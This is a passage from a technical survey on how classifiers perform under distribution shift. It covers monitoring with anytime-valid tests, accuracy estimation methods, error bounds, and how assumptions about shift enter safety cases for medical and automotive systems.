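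A monitor that labeled 5% of the traffic was slow to detect such changes. It detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 labels, or 40,000 requests.

### Monitoring over time

If a hospital repeats its audit every month on fresh data, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year even when nothing has changed. An *anytime-valid* test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often staff look at the result.

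One such test works like a series of bets against the safety case. Suppose the claimed limit on the error is 1%. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each randomly chosen labeled case, multiplies it by 1 + λ_t · (y − 0.01), where y is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The bet size, λ_t, must be fixed before the label arrives. With λ_t = 4, a mistake multiplies the wealth by 4.96 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.96. If the true error is 1% or less, the wealth cannot grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Staff can therefore check the wealth after every label and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

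The test still needs many labels to detect a small rise in error. If the error rises to 5%, this bet reaches 20 after roughly 90 labels. If it rises only to 2%, a bet of 4 usually loses money, and even the best bet for that rate takes roughly 850 labels to reach 20. A hospital that labels one case in 20 would see about 17,000 patients before it had that many labels.

Labels take time to obtain, so many monitors do without them. Sandoval and Topcu's survey includes one approach that needs labels because it tracks observed losses, and several that track the inputs, the classifier's scores or an estimate of its accuracy. The label-free monitors can react within minutes, but they detect changes in the data, which may or may not increase the error.

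Leong tested a label-free monitor on four classifiers of harmful content. The monitor compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a reference set and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. After a sudden switch to paraphrased harmful prompts, the average delay ranged from 28 to 86 messages, depending on the classifier. After a switch to prompts that mixed languages, it ranged from 32 to 94. The reference messages were harmless and the new ones mostly harmful, so the experiment measured how fast the monitor detects a change in the mix of messages, not how fast it detects a fall in accuracy.

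Harmless variety in the traffic can also trigger alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform reference traffic with a mixture that included programming questions and creative writing, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

This monitor has no anytime guarantee, because Leong set its threshold by simulation over a limited period. Leong also tried a betting test on the scores, which would have the guarantee if the average score on normal traffic were known exactly. Estimating that average from 500 messages raised the false-alarm rate in simulations from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5%. A betting test on labeled mistakes needs no such estimate, because its reference value is the error limit stated in the safety case.

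After an alarm, Leong's system tries to repair its prediction sets with weighted conformal prediction, using estimated density ratios. For one classifier, paraphrased prompts cut the share of sets containing the true label from 91% to 39.5%, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%, still below the 90% goal. For the other three, reweighting gained at most 1.5 percentage points on the same prompts. The model that estimated the ratios could separate old messages from new ones perfectly, so every old message received the same minimum weight. On a different set of harmful prompts, reducing the classifiers' internal features to 32 numbers fixed this in two cases, raising the share from 55.5% to 88.5% and from 69% to 89.5%. These results come with no guarantee, and the labels had also changed from all harmless to all harmful, which the theory behind the weights does not allow.

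Sandoval and Topcu combined the two kinds of monitoring, using label-free alarms to decide when to collect labels. In their detection test, a new category of harmful content rose from nothing to 30% of a safety classifier's traffic over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 7,300 items had arrived since the change began, roughly 420 of them from the new category. On unchanged traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs.

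In a separate experiment, each alarm led to an audit, and the developers used the audit's labels to update the small model that corrects the classifier's outputs. This brought performance back to within a set tolerance of its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases, and the median number of labels used was 600.

This arrangement showed a weakness when several new categories arrived one after another. After each repair, the monitor took the changed traffic as its new reference. In two of five such sequences, a later category raised no alarm, so there was no audit, and Sandoval and Topcu had no labels to confirm that the change was harmless. Labeling a small random share of cases at all times, even without an alarm, would close this gap, but only as fast as the labels accumulate.

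## Are real shifts as bad as the worst case?

Labels often arrive too late to inform the decision to deploy. Developers with only unlabeled inputs can still take a fifth view, common among practitioners, that the impossibility theorems describe contrived pairs of distributions. In the example with odd and even points, we chose the labels of the even points to defeat the learner, but nobody chooses the diagnoses at a new hospital that way. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, remark that a worst-case labeling rule would give a classifier 0% accuracy, which practitioners don't see.

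The theorists can accept that real shifts are mild. Ben-David and colleagues took it for granted that adaptation often works, and their theorems rule out only a guarantee without further assumptions. The mildness of real shifts is a further assumption, and the dispute is over whether anyone can state it exactly enough to use and whether it is true.

### Averaging over possible shifts

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replace the worst case with an average. They assume covariate shift and describe the developers' knowledge by a *prior*, a probability distribution over triples of source inputs, target inputs and labeling rule. The learner receives labeled source examples and unlabeled target inputs from one triple drawn from the prior. Its score is its target error averaged over the prior, so difficult but rare triples have little effect on the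 score.

The best possible learner follows from Bayes' rule.

1. It discards every labeling rule that contradicts a source label, and updates the probabilities of the remaining rules in light of the inputs.
2. For each target input, it adds up the probabilities of the rules that give each label, and outputs the label with the largest total.

With two classes, the average error of this learner, e, is the probability of the less likely label, averaged over the target inputs.

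In the example with odd and even points, suppose the prior gives 99% probability to the labeling g′, which assigns 0 to all points, and 1% to g, which assigns 1 to the even points. The best learner labels every even point 0, and its average error is 1%. If the prior gave each labeling 50%, the average error would be 50%, as in the worst case.

A prior can also distinguish easy shifts from hard ones with the same coverage. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, the source inputs lie on a quarter of a circle, and the labeling rule is a straight boundary through the center at an unknown angle. The target inputs lie on either the opposite quarter or a neighboring one, so the source covers none of them and u is 100% in both cases. If they lie on the opposite quarter, the source labels determine all the target labels, and the best learner makes no errors. If they lie on a neighboring quarter,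 its average error is 12.5%.

To measure how hard a task is, Dong and colleagues propose the *posterior target label uncertainty*, U. This is the entropy of the label probabilities in step 2, averaged over target inputs. For two classes, the entropy is 0 bits when the label is certain and 1 bit when both labels are equally likely. They prove that every learner's average error is at least

U²/4 + e².

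The two-class bound holds because a label with probability q has entropy of at most 2√(q(1 − q)). Squaring and averaging gives U² ≤ 4(e − e²), and no learner can have a lower average error than e. With the 50% prior, U is 1 and the bound is exactly 50%. With the 99% prior, U is about 0.08 and the bound is 0.17%, well below the true 1%. A small U therefore doesn't show that a classifier is safe, although a large one can show that a task is hopeless. Anyone who can calculate U can also calculate e directly, without the bound.

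In a safety case, the developers would have to explain where the prior came from. Their data cannot correct the odds it sets between g and g′, because both produce the same data. The odds are still 99 to 1 after a million examples. If the right prior was 90%, the average error is 10%, and the developers could not tell from their samples. Dong and colleagues concede that practitioners often lack a precise prior, but they expect one to be available in some cases, for instance when related graphical models describe S and T.

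A low average error over possible hospitals also doesn't guarantee a low error at a particular hospital. In the example, an average error of 1% means a 1% chance that every answer is wrong. In general, with an average error of 1%, up to a tenth of hospitals could have an error of 10%.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most practitioners look for a measurable quantity that has tracked accuracy in past shifts, rather than writing down a prior. They usually choose a neural network's confidence score for its answer. Garg and colleagues, who also proved that target accuracy is not identifiable without assumptions, proposed a simple method called *average thresholded confidence* (ATC).

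1. On labeled source data, find the threshold for which the share of examples with lower confidence equals the classifier's error rate.
2. On target inputs, report the share with confidence below the same threshold as the estimated error.

If a classifier misclassifies 5% of the home hospital's images, the threshold is the confidence score below which 5% of those images fall. If 12% of the new hospital's images score below that threshold, the classifier's estimated error there is 12%.

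Garg and colleagues tested ATC on photographs with artificial blur and noise, on newly collected versions of standard photo collections, and on satellite images, cell images, product reviews and online comments. It was typically two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. For natural changes to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 5.8 for the best earlier method. The estimates were much worse when the target contained kinds of object absent from training, such as new breeds within a known class, with average errors from 6.6 to 18.3 points on four such collections.

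ATC works when errors and low confidence have the same cause. For example, a classifier might combine one reliable feature with a shortcut that misleads it on 10% of source images and 40% of target images. If it gets half of the misled images wrong, its error rises from 5% to 20%. If only misled images have low confidence, a threshold with 5% of source images below it has half of the misled ones below it. On the target, 20% of images then fall below the threshold, which matches the true error. Garg and colleagues prove a result of this kind for linear classifiers, and also show that ATC can underestimate the error if the reliable feature takes a narrower range of values in the target.

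Newer estimators try to fix specific weaknesses. When one class is rare, a network tends to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one, so Li and colleagues adjust the confidence scores separately for each class. They also combine several kinds of score. They tested the method in 6,572 settings, mostly with changes in how the images were acquired. It cut the estimation error by more than half for segmentation, the task of outlining structures such as lesions.

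*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticizes the common practice of drawing all the evidence from the model under test, because that model's predictions become biased under the shifts that matter. It adds a second, more general model as a check. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) identifies another common weakness in performance estimators: they usually assume covariate shift.

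### The disagreement discrepancy

An estimate that is right on average may still be too optimistic half the time. Rosenfeld and Garg wanted an upper bound that is nearly always valid. They define the *disagreement discrepancy* of two classifiers as

Δ(h, h′) = Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)].

If f is the true labeling rule, then Err_T(h) = Err_S(h) + Δ(h, f) by definition. Since f is unknown on the target, they train a *critic* h′ to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on as many target inputs as possible. They then assume that

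Δ(h, f) ≤ Δ(h, h′).

In words, the truth is no worse for h than the most hostile critic that the search finds. With m source examples and n target inputs, it follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Err_T(h) ≤ Err_S(h) + Δ(h, h′) + √((m + 4n)·ln(1/δ)/(2mn)),

where the first two terms on the right are the values measured on the samples. For example, a classifier errs on 5% of source examples, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 20% of target inputs. With 3,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 1%, the bound is 5% + 18% + 6% = 29%.

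The search resembles step 2 of Rejectron, but Goldwasser and colleagues had to assume that H contains the true rule. Here the true rule may lie outside H, as long as some critic in H is at least as unfavourable to the classifier. The bound is also usually tighter than the one based on the HΔH-divergence, because it depends only on disagreements with the classifier in use, not on those between every pair of classifiers in H.

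Rosenfeld and Garg point out, though, that the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. In the example with odd and even points, no cutoff rule can produce a discrepancy above 0.01 for the rule "always 0", but the true discrepancy is 1 if the even points have label 1. Rosenfeld and Garg consider such labelings unlikely. They argue that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the source labels implies a low target error, a low target error is more likely than a very complicated true labeling.

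The evidence for this comes from trials on 11 image datasets. Some of the networks were trained with domain-adversarial training, a way of learning invariant representations. The critics were linear functions of either a network's internal features or its final outputs. The table compares the bounds with four methods that only estimate accuracy.

| Method | Average gap between predicted and true accuracy | Accuracy not overestimated, ordinary training | Accuracy not overestimated, domain-adversarial training |
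|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 11 points | 12% | 2% |
| Difference of confidences | 10 points | 17% | 2% |
| ATC | 7 points | 30% | 18% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 7 points | 26% | 18% |
| Critic on final outputs | 15 points | 99% | 75% |
| Critic on internal features | 28 points | 100% | 100% |

The gaps are for ordinary training. An unbiased estimator would overestimate accuracy about half the time, so the first four methods were clearly too optimistic, not just imprecise. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that these methods became more optimistic as true accuracy fell.

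The 75% arises because domain-adversarial training penalizes features that separate source from target, and a critic with a large discrepancy would separate them. The training therefore removes the critics that the bound relies on, without necessarily removing the errors. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from their assumption, which users of the other methods usually can't do.

Mishra and Liu repeated the comparison in 2025 on a slightly different set of collections and got nearly the same coverage for the original method. They argue that the critic is too adversarial where source and target overlap, since a good source classifier should do well on both in that region. Their variant gives less weight to disagreement on target inputs that resemble source inputs. With critics on the final outputs, it narrowed the average gap from 15 to 12 points, but the bound then held in 93.4% of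 cases instead of 98.9%. The nominal confidence was 99%, so the tighter bound failed more often than it should.

### Accuracy on the line

A different reason for optimism comes from comparing many models on the same shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each one's target accuracy against its source accuracy. After they rescaled both axes with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, the points often fell close to a straight line:

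Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

For example, with a = 1 and b = −0.6, a model with 95% source accuracy has 85% target accuracy, and one with 90% has 75%. The line explained over 99% of the variation for several re-collected photo sets, and 98% for satellite images from later years. The domain adaptation bounds don't predict this regularity, because they only limit how far target accuracy can differ from source accuracy and allow any pattern within that limit.

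Finding the line takes target labels, but *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate it without them. Developers train several networks and measure how often pairs of them agree on source inputs and on target inputs. These agreement rates often fall on a line too, with nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy, so developers can estimate a and b from unlabeled inputs. They can check whether the agreement rates fall on a line before trusting the result. *Agreement-on-the-Line* doesn't present the pattern as universal, and it could mislead in the example of the odd and even points, where cutoff rules that fit the source labels agree with one another on nearly every even point, whether they are all right there or all wrong.

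Exceptions appeared from the start. Miller and colleagues found no usable linear relationship between source and target accuracy on Camelyon17, a tumor-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. On ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that the correlation drops to 0 when ordinary vision models are pooled with models trained on images and text, because each family follows its own line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy.

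Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that the line can hide such reversals. They trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth, from another hospital system. On all 71,433 target images, the models' source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. They then searched those images and found 55,000, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the source data tended to do worse on these images.

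A search through enough images might always find an awkward subset, so Salaudeen and colleagues used separate groups of models for the search and the final test. Randomly chosen subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a weak one. The size of the effect also varied. On drawings of objects, the search found a reversal in only about 6% of images. Even where the correlation is negative, it concerns only the order of the models, and all of them could still be accurate enough on the selected images.

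If the reversed images are common, a hospital whose patients resemble them would be an ordinary one. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues more broadly that standard tests show accuracy on the line because they leave out the shifts they should measure, those in which a shortcut becomes harmful.

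### Harder tests of accuracy prediction

Researchers had tested the methods for predicting accuracy mostly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, often with artificial corruptions. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them on 29 target data sets with 1,444 trained models. For each data set, they measured the rank correlation between predicted and true performance, which is 1 if a method puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses the order. They called a method effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

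| Target data | ATC | Agreement on the line | Best of the ten | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet, collected again | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Online comments about different groups | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Tumor tissue from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.80 | 2 |
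| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 0.78 | 1 |

At least half of the methods were effective on only 8 of the 29 data sets. The two medical rows are the most worrying, because developers who rely on a method with a strongly negative correlation will tend to choose the worst models. No method was safe to choose in advance. Confidence optimal transport had the highest correlation on tumor tissue, at 0.80, but its correlation on the chest X-rays was −0.79. The method that was best on those X-rays had a correlation of −0.85 on the online comments.

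Yu and colleagues attribute many of the failures to shortcuts. Most blond people in one collection of portraits are women, so networks trained on it tend to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. A method that estimates accuracy from confidence then overestimates the network's accuracy on blond men. When Yu and colleagues formed subgroups without a strong shortcut, the failures disappeared.

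Some newer results are better, but they address narrower problems. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models across three changes of hospital. The best rank correlation was 0.943, which for six models means the method swapped only one adjacent pair. A hospital could use such a ranking to choose a model, but the best of the six may still be too inaccurate to use.

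*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) generates altered images to simulate a new scanner or a different mix of patients. The simulated change in performance had the same direction as the real one in every case for scanners and in 83% of cases for patients' recorded sex. This approach helps with changes that developers have thought of and can simulate.

### Changed inputs or changed labels?

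The cause of a bad result determines whether it counts against the first view or the second. With labeled samples from both S and T, developers can split a rise in error into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to changed label probabilities. The simplest way is to calculate the target error as if every input had kept its source label probabilities.

The classifier that predicts pneumonia from a shadow had a source error of 15%. Under label shift, its target error was 19%, but it would have been 13% if the label probabilities had stayed as they were in the source. The changed inputs therefore lowered the error by 2 points, and the changed label probabilities raised it by 6. Someone who looked only at the total rise of 4 points would underestimate how much the labels had changed.

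This calculation fails for inputs that the source never produces. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) therefore compares labels only on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs common under both S and T. If p and q are the probabilities of an input under S and T, its weight is proportional to pq/(p + q). The paper splits the change in error into three steps: from source inputs to shared inputs, from source labels to target labels on the shared inputs, and from shared inputs to target inputs.

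For the shadow classifier, these steps contribute −1, +13 and −8 points. The total is still 4, but labels now account for 13 points instead of 6, because images with the shadow are more common in the shared distribution than in the target. A claim that labels caused a certain share of a drop is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs used for the comparison.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, 2023) applied this kind of analysis to natural shifts in five collections of tabular data, such as census records from different American states. They trained models in 86,000 configurations and found that changes in label probabilities were the most common kind of shift. This is evidence against assuming covariate shift for such data. A table with a few dozen columns leaves out much that affects a person's income, so people with identical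 records can easily have different prospects in different states. The result may not carry over to images, because an image such as an X-ray contains more of what determines its label.

### Three classifiers after a move

A well-known real case is the sepsis model sold by Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, which had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. The comparison doesn't show which assumption failed, because both the patients and the definition of sepsis had changed, and a different definition changes the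 labels even for identical patients.

Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumors in the Camelyon17 tissue images. Networks that were 95% accurate on tissue from the original hospitals ranged from about 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing, to 95% accurate on tissue from a new hospital. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and scanned the tissue.

Some of these networks were right about 95% of the time in both settings, so the joint error λ is at most about 10% for any class that contains them. The assumption of a shared good classifier therefore held reasonably well. But source error did not predict target error, because networks that were good on the target and networks that were useless there scored the same on the source test. The first impossibility theorem covers a similar situation, in which λ is small but the inputs differ, although nobody constructed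 this case to defeat a learner.

The third case is Leong's simulated switch to paraphrased harmful prompts. After the switch, one classifier's prediction sets contained the true label for 39.5% of messages instead of 91%. The labels changed along with the inputs, and for some classifiers the old and new messages showed no sign of overlap. Neither the coverage argument nor a simple correction for class frequencies would have been enough.

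### What past shifts show about the next one

Every method in this section relies on the next shift being like earlier ones. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that whether to trust a method because it has always worked is an old philosophical problem, which they don't try to solve. But part of the problem is statistical, and the ordinary test from the first section applies to that part if each data point is a whole shift instead of a single image.

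The bound with critics on internal features held in every trial with ordinary training, and the published percentages fit a total of 90 trials. If these were independent draws from the shifts that developers will meet, the bound would fail in at most 3.3% of future shifts, with 95% confidence. But the trials used only 11 image collections, with several networks and targets for each. If each collection counts as one draw, the limit rises to 24%.

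The collections aren't a random sample either. Researchers chose them because labeled data existed and the task made sense in both settings, which favors shifts that don't change what the labels mean.

Two experiments tested whether lessons from known shifts carry over to new ones. Rosenfeld and Garg adjusted the older estimators to reach a chosen rate of valid bounds on all but one collection, then applied the same adjustment to the one left out. The estimators came close to the chosen rate but did not reach it. Garg and colleagues tuned an older estimator on labeled shifts within familiar subpopulations, then tested it on unfamiliar ones. Tuning cut its average error from 24 to 13 points, but ATC had an average error of 10 points without any tuning. Past shifts were informative in both experiments, but not precise enough to support a claim of one error in 100.

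A developer could build a better record by auditing the classifier at hospitals chosen at random from those that might buy it, and publishing every result. If the developer audited 59 hospitals this way and found the error below the stated limit at every one, it could be 95% confident that the error exceeds the limit at no more than 5% of possible buyers, ignoring the sampling error of each audit. The same record could provide the kind of prior that Dong and colleagues need. The record would apply to a new hospital only if that hospital could equally well have been one of the 59, and even then there would be up to a 5% chance that the error there exceeds the limit.

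## Which assumptions a safety case can defend

Even after 59 successful audits, developers have to assume that the next hospital resembles the others. They defend such an assumption in a safety case, which consists of a *claim* about a system in a stated setting, *evidence* such as test results, and an *argument* that connects the two.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to draw a safety case as a diagram. Developers put the main claim at the top and split it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. They attach assumptions to the claims that depend on them, so a reviewer can see which claims lose their support if an assumption is false.

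A classifier's error rate usually enters near the bottom of a safety case. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. Safety engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a competent human driver. They then work out how many signs the car will meet in that distance, which gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so the engineers convert this probability into a requirement on single frames. The detector must find a stop sign within 80 meters in 95% of frames.

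Both conversions depend on T. Suppose one missed sign per 1,000 miles is acceptable and the car meets 200 signs in that distance, so it may miss 0.5% of them. In a town with twice as many signs, the same detector would miss twice as many per 1,000 miles at the same error rate. The step from signs to frames is also risky if developers check the 95% only as an average. The detector might miss a few frames of every sign, which does little harm, but with the same average it could miss every frame of the one sign in 20 that stands behind a branch. The car would then miss 5% of signs, ten times the limit.

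### Five tests for an assumption

In their impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues set three requirements for an assumption that links S and T. A domain expert should have a reliable sense of whether, and how far, it holds for the task at hand. It should also have a precise mathematical form and be strong enough to yield a guarantee. They had the impression that very few assumptions in use met all three requirements, and their theorems cover only whether an assumption is strong enough.

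Staff should also be able to check the assumption while the system runs, because it may become false after installation. Ideally, the operator (here, the hospital) can enforce it too.

| Assumption | Can an expert judge it? | Is it precise? | Does it yield a guarantee? | Can staff check it in operation? | Can the operator enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded density ratio | For recorded categories, not for whole images | Yes | With covariate shift | For recorded categories, without labels | For recorded categories |
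| Overlapping support | Partly | Yes | No, even with covariate shift | Only for a declared region | For a declared region |
| Covariate shift | Partly | Yes | With a ratio bound | Only with labels | Partly, through shared labeling rules |
| Small λ | If the labeling rule is simple | Yes, once H is fixed | With a small divergence | Only with labels | No |
| Known labeling class | If a written rule defines the label | Yes | Yes, if the system may refuse inputs | Only with labels | Rarely |
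| Stable target between audits | For changes that staff know about | Yes, as a limit on change | Yes, together with an audit | Partly without labels | Partly |

The best defense of a bounded density ratio is that hospital staff can check it by counting. If the records list the machine, the ward and the patient's age band, staff can compare each combination's share of images at the two hospitals. The hospital can also enforce the bound. Suppose portable X-rays from intensive care are 40 times as common at the new hospital as at the original one, and the safety case allows only B = 10. The system can accept a random quarter of these images and send the rest to a radiologist. The accepted X-rays' share of all images at the new hospital is then only 10 times the share that such X-rays had at the original one. But a bound on the ratio doesn't limit the target error without an assumption about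 labels. In the example of the shadow on the X-ray, B was 1.62 and the target error could be anything.

Overlapping support fails the third test because it allows inputs so rare in the source that a sample of any planned size may miss them. Its advantage is that the question for an expert is easy: does the new hospital have any kind of patient or machine that the old one never had? A "yes" shows that the assumption is false, but a "no" is much weaker evidence that it holds, because experts can list only the differences they think of.

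The covariate shift assumption is easiest to defend when people read the label off the input. If a label records what a radiologist sees in a picture, and radiologists at both hospitals follow the same written rule, the same picture should get the same label. The hospital can help by adopting that rule. This defense fails when the label records something the picture doesn't fully determine, such as a laboratory-confirmed infection. The probability of infection given the picture then depends on how common the infection is, and a labeling rule can't change that.

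Assuming a small λ still allows some labels to differ between the old and new data. Some tumor-detection networks did well at both the old and the new hospitals, which suggests that the assumption can be realistic. But other networks with the same score at the old hospitals failed at the new one, so developers also need a small divergence. The hospital cannot enforce a small λ, and choosing a richer class H to make a small λ more likely tends to increase the divergence.

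Assuming a known labeling class is more demanding, because some rule in H must label every input correctly under both S and T. The assumption is easiest to defend when a written rule creates the labels. For the enlarged-heart rule, developers can name the class, and a hospital can adopt the rule. Nobody can write down such a class for pneumonia. Where the assumption holds, a system that may refuse inputs needs no assumption about which inputs arrive.

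The assumption that the target stays stable between audits is the easiest of the six to defend, because it compares one hospital with itself a few months earlier. Stated precisely, it limits the total variation distance between the labeled data at the last audit and today. If that distance is at most 2%, the error of any fixed classifier has risen by at most 2 percentage points. Staff usually know about a new scanner or a changed referral policy, and the hospital can schedule an audit after each one. Gradual changes are harder to detect. In the experiments by Priye and colleagues, monitoring usually missed a change of about 2%, so routine checks could not confirm that limit.

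No assumption about labels passes the fourth test without new labels, because unlabeled data cannot identify a classifier's target error. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses monitoring to ensure that design-time assumptions stay valid throughout a system's life. A monitor that receives only inputs can do this for B and u but not for η or λ.

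### Conditions that the operator imposes

Overlapping support is hard to defend as an assumption about which images will arrive, but a hospital can replace the assumption with a rule. Its software can accept only frontal images of adults from a list of well-tested machines and send everything else to a radiologist. Every accepted image then satisfies the condition, whereas a hospital that merely assumed no other images would arrive could be wrong without noticing.

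A gate that refuses uncovered inputs removes u from the three-term bound, B · Err_S(h) + u + η, because the classifier never labels those inputs. Staff can instead read u from a log as the refusal rate. Radiologists then have to spend time reading the refused inputs, and a safety case for the whole service has to count their mistakes separately.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes such a gate for the traffic-sign detector. A program that prepares the camera's pictures can reject any that are too dark or noisy, or that show signs of a damaged sensor, and the rejection can put the car into a safe state. The detector's developers can then rely on the quality of the pictures that reach it.

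A gate can act only on what it observes, so it cannot enforce a relation between images and diagnoses. Its observations may also be wrong. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) discusses robots that must judge from sensor data whether they are inside their certified conditions. That judgment may become unreliable if the data drift from those used for certification. The paper calls guarantees in that case an open problem. A hospital gate that reads the machine's name from the image file is simpler than a learned detector of unfamiliar images, but it still fails if a technician enters the wrong name.

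### A triage argument from end to end

Suppose a classifier sorts chest X-rays into urgent and routine. Its developers want to claim that it misclassifies at most 5% of the images it accepts at a new hospital, but they have no labels from that hospital yet.

1. The classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 random images from the home hospital, so its source error is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence.
2. A gate refuses images outside a declared list of cells. It accepts 90% of the new hospital's images.
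3. Counts show that no accepted cell is more than ten times as common at the new hospital as at home, so B = 10. If label probabilities in the cells stayed the same, at most 10 × 0.1% = 1% of all images would be both accepted and wrong.
4. Radiologists from both hospitals compare their labeling rules and their patients. They judge that label probabilities on accepted images differ by at most 3% on average, so η = 3%.
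5. In total, at most 1% + 3% = 4% of all images are accepted and wrong. Since the gate accepts 90% of images, this is at most 4%/0.9, or about 4.4%, of the accepted ones.

The claim of 5% therefore holds if the premises do. The bound is slightly loose, because the drift affects only accepted images and so adds errors on at most 2.7% of all images. This brings the total error to at most 3.7% of all images, or 4.1% of the accepted ones.

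The judgment in step 4 is harder than it looks because the argument works with cells, so η must also cover changes in the mix of patients inside each cell. Those changes added 3.4 percentage points in the earlier example of portable X-ray machines. The radiologists could test part of their judgment by having staff from the new hospital relabel a sample of home images. But with B = 10, disagreement on 0.3% of home images could become disagreement on 3% of images at the new hospital.

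Once the hospital can label its own images, it can audit the classifier on a random sample of accepted images. If the classifier gets 30 of 3,000 wrong, its error on accepted images is at most about 1.4% with 95% confidence. This bound is less than a third of the label-free one, and it doesn't depend on the home hospital's data.

| Number | What it rests on | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Source error of 0.1% | 3,000 random home images without a mistake | When anyone changes the classifier or its threshold |
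| 90% accepted | The gate's log | Staff can update it daily |
| B = 10 | Counts of images in each cell at both hospitals | When any accepted cell's ratio rises above 10 |
| η = 3% | Radiologists' judgment | When labeling rules, referrals or the patients within a cell change, perhaps unnoticed |
| Audit bound of 1.4% | 3,000 random accepted images with correct labels | When the classifier, gate, patients, equipment or labeling rules change |

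A classifier may still be safe after a number has expired. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a shift may invalidate the calibration behind one of a system's thresholds without making the system unsafe. It recommends tying each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that developers know what to test again after a change. For the triage system, a new classifier would require a new source test, but the cell counts would still be valid.

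An error rate clearly above 4.4% in the audit would also show that at least one premise of the label-free argument was false. But a rate of 1% would not confirm that η is below 3%, because some label changes turn wrong answers into right ones.

Both bounds can hold even if the classifier misses every urgent case. If 1.2% of images are urgent, the prevalence of pneumonia in the NIH data, a classifier that calls every image routine has an error of only 1.2%, which is below both 4.4% and 1.4%. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim about missed cases. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier misses at most 5% of urgent cases, an audit needs at least 59 urgent cases without a miss, which takes about 4,900 random images. The label-free argument cannot support such a claim, because a drift of 3% is larger than the whole urgent class.

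### What standards and regulators ask for

Developers of automated vehicles already declare an *operational design domain*, which lists the conditions, such as types of road and weather, in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. The standard ISO 34503 sets out how to describe one. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* treats any operation outside the domain as invalidating all the guarantees that depend on the domain.

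A design domain deals with u, as the hospital's gate does. It lists which conditions may occur but not how often, so it does not limit B. If fog made up 1% of test driving and makes up 20% of driving in a new city, the car is still inside its domain, but the density ratio for fog is 20.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), Paterson and colleagues' method, requires an assumption about shift. In the last of its six stages, developers record what inputs they expect in operation and how they will notice use outside the safe scope. AMLAS doesn't prescribe the form of this assumption, so developers could write B = 10 or only that conditions will be similar. Its list of deployment assumptions covers inputs, hardware and software, but not changes in label probabilities.

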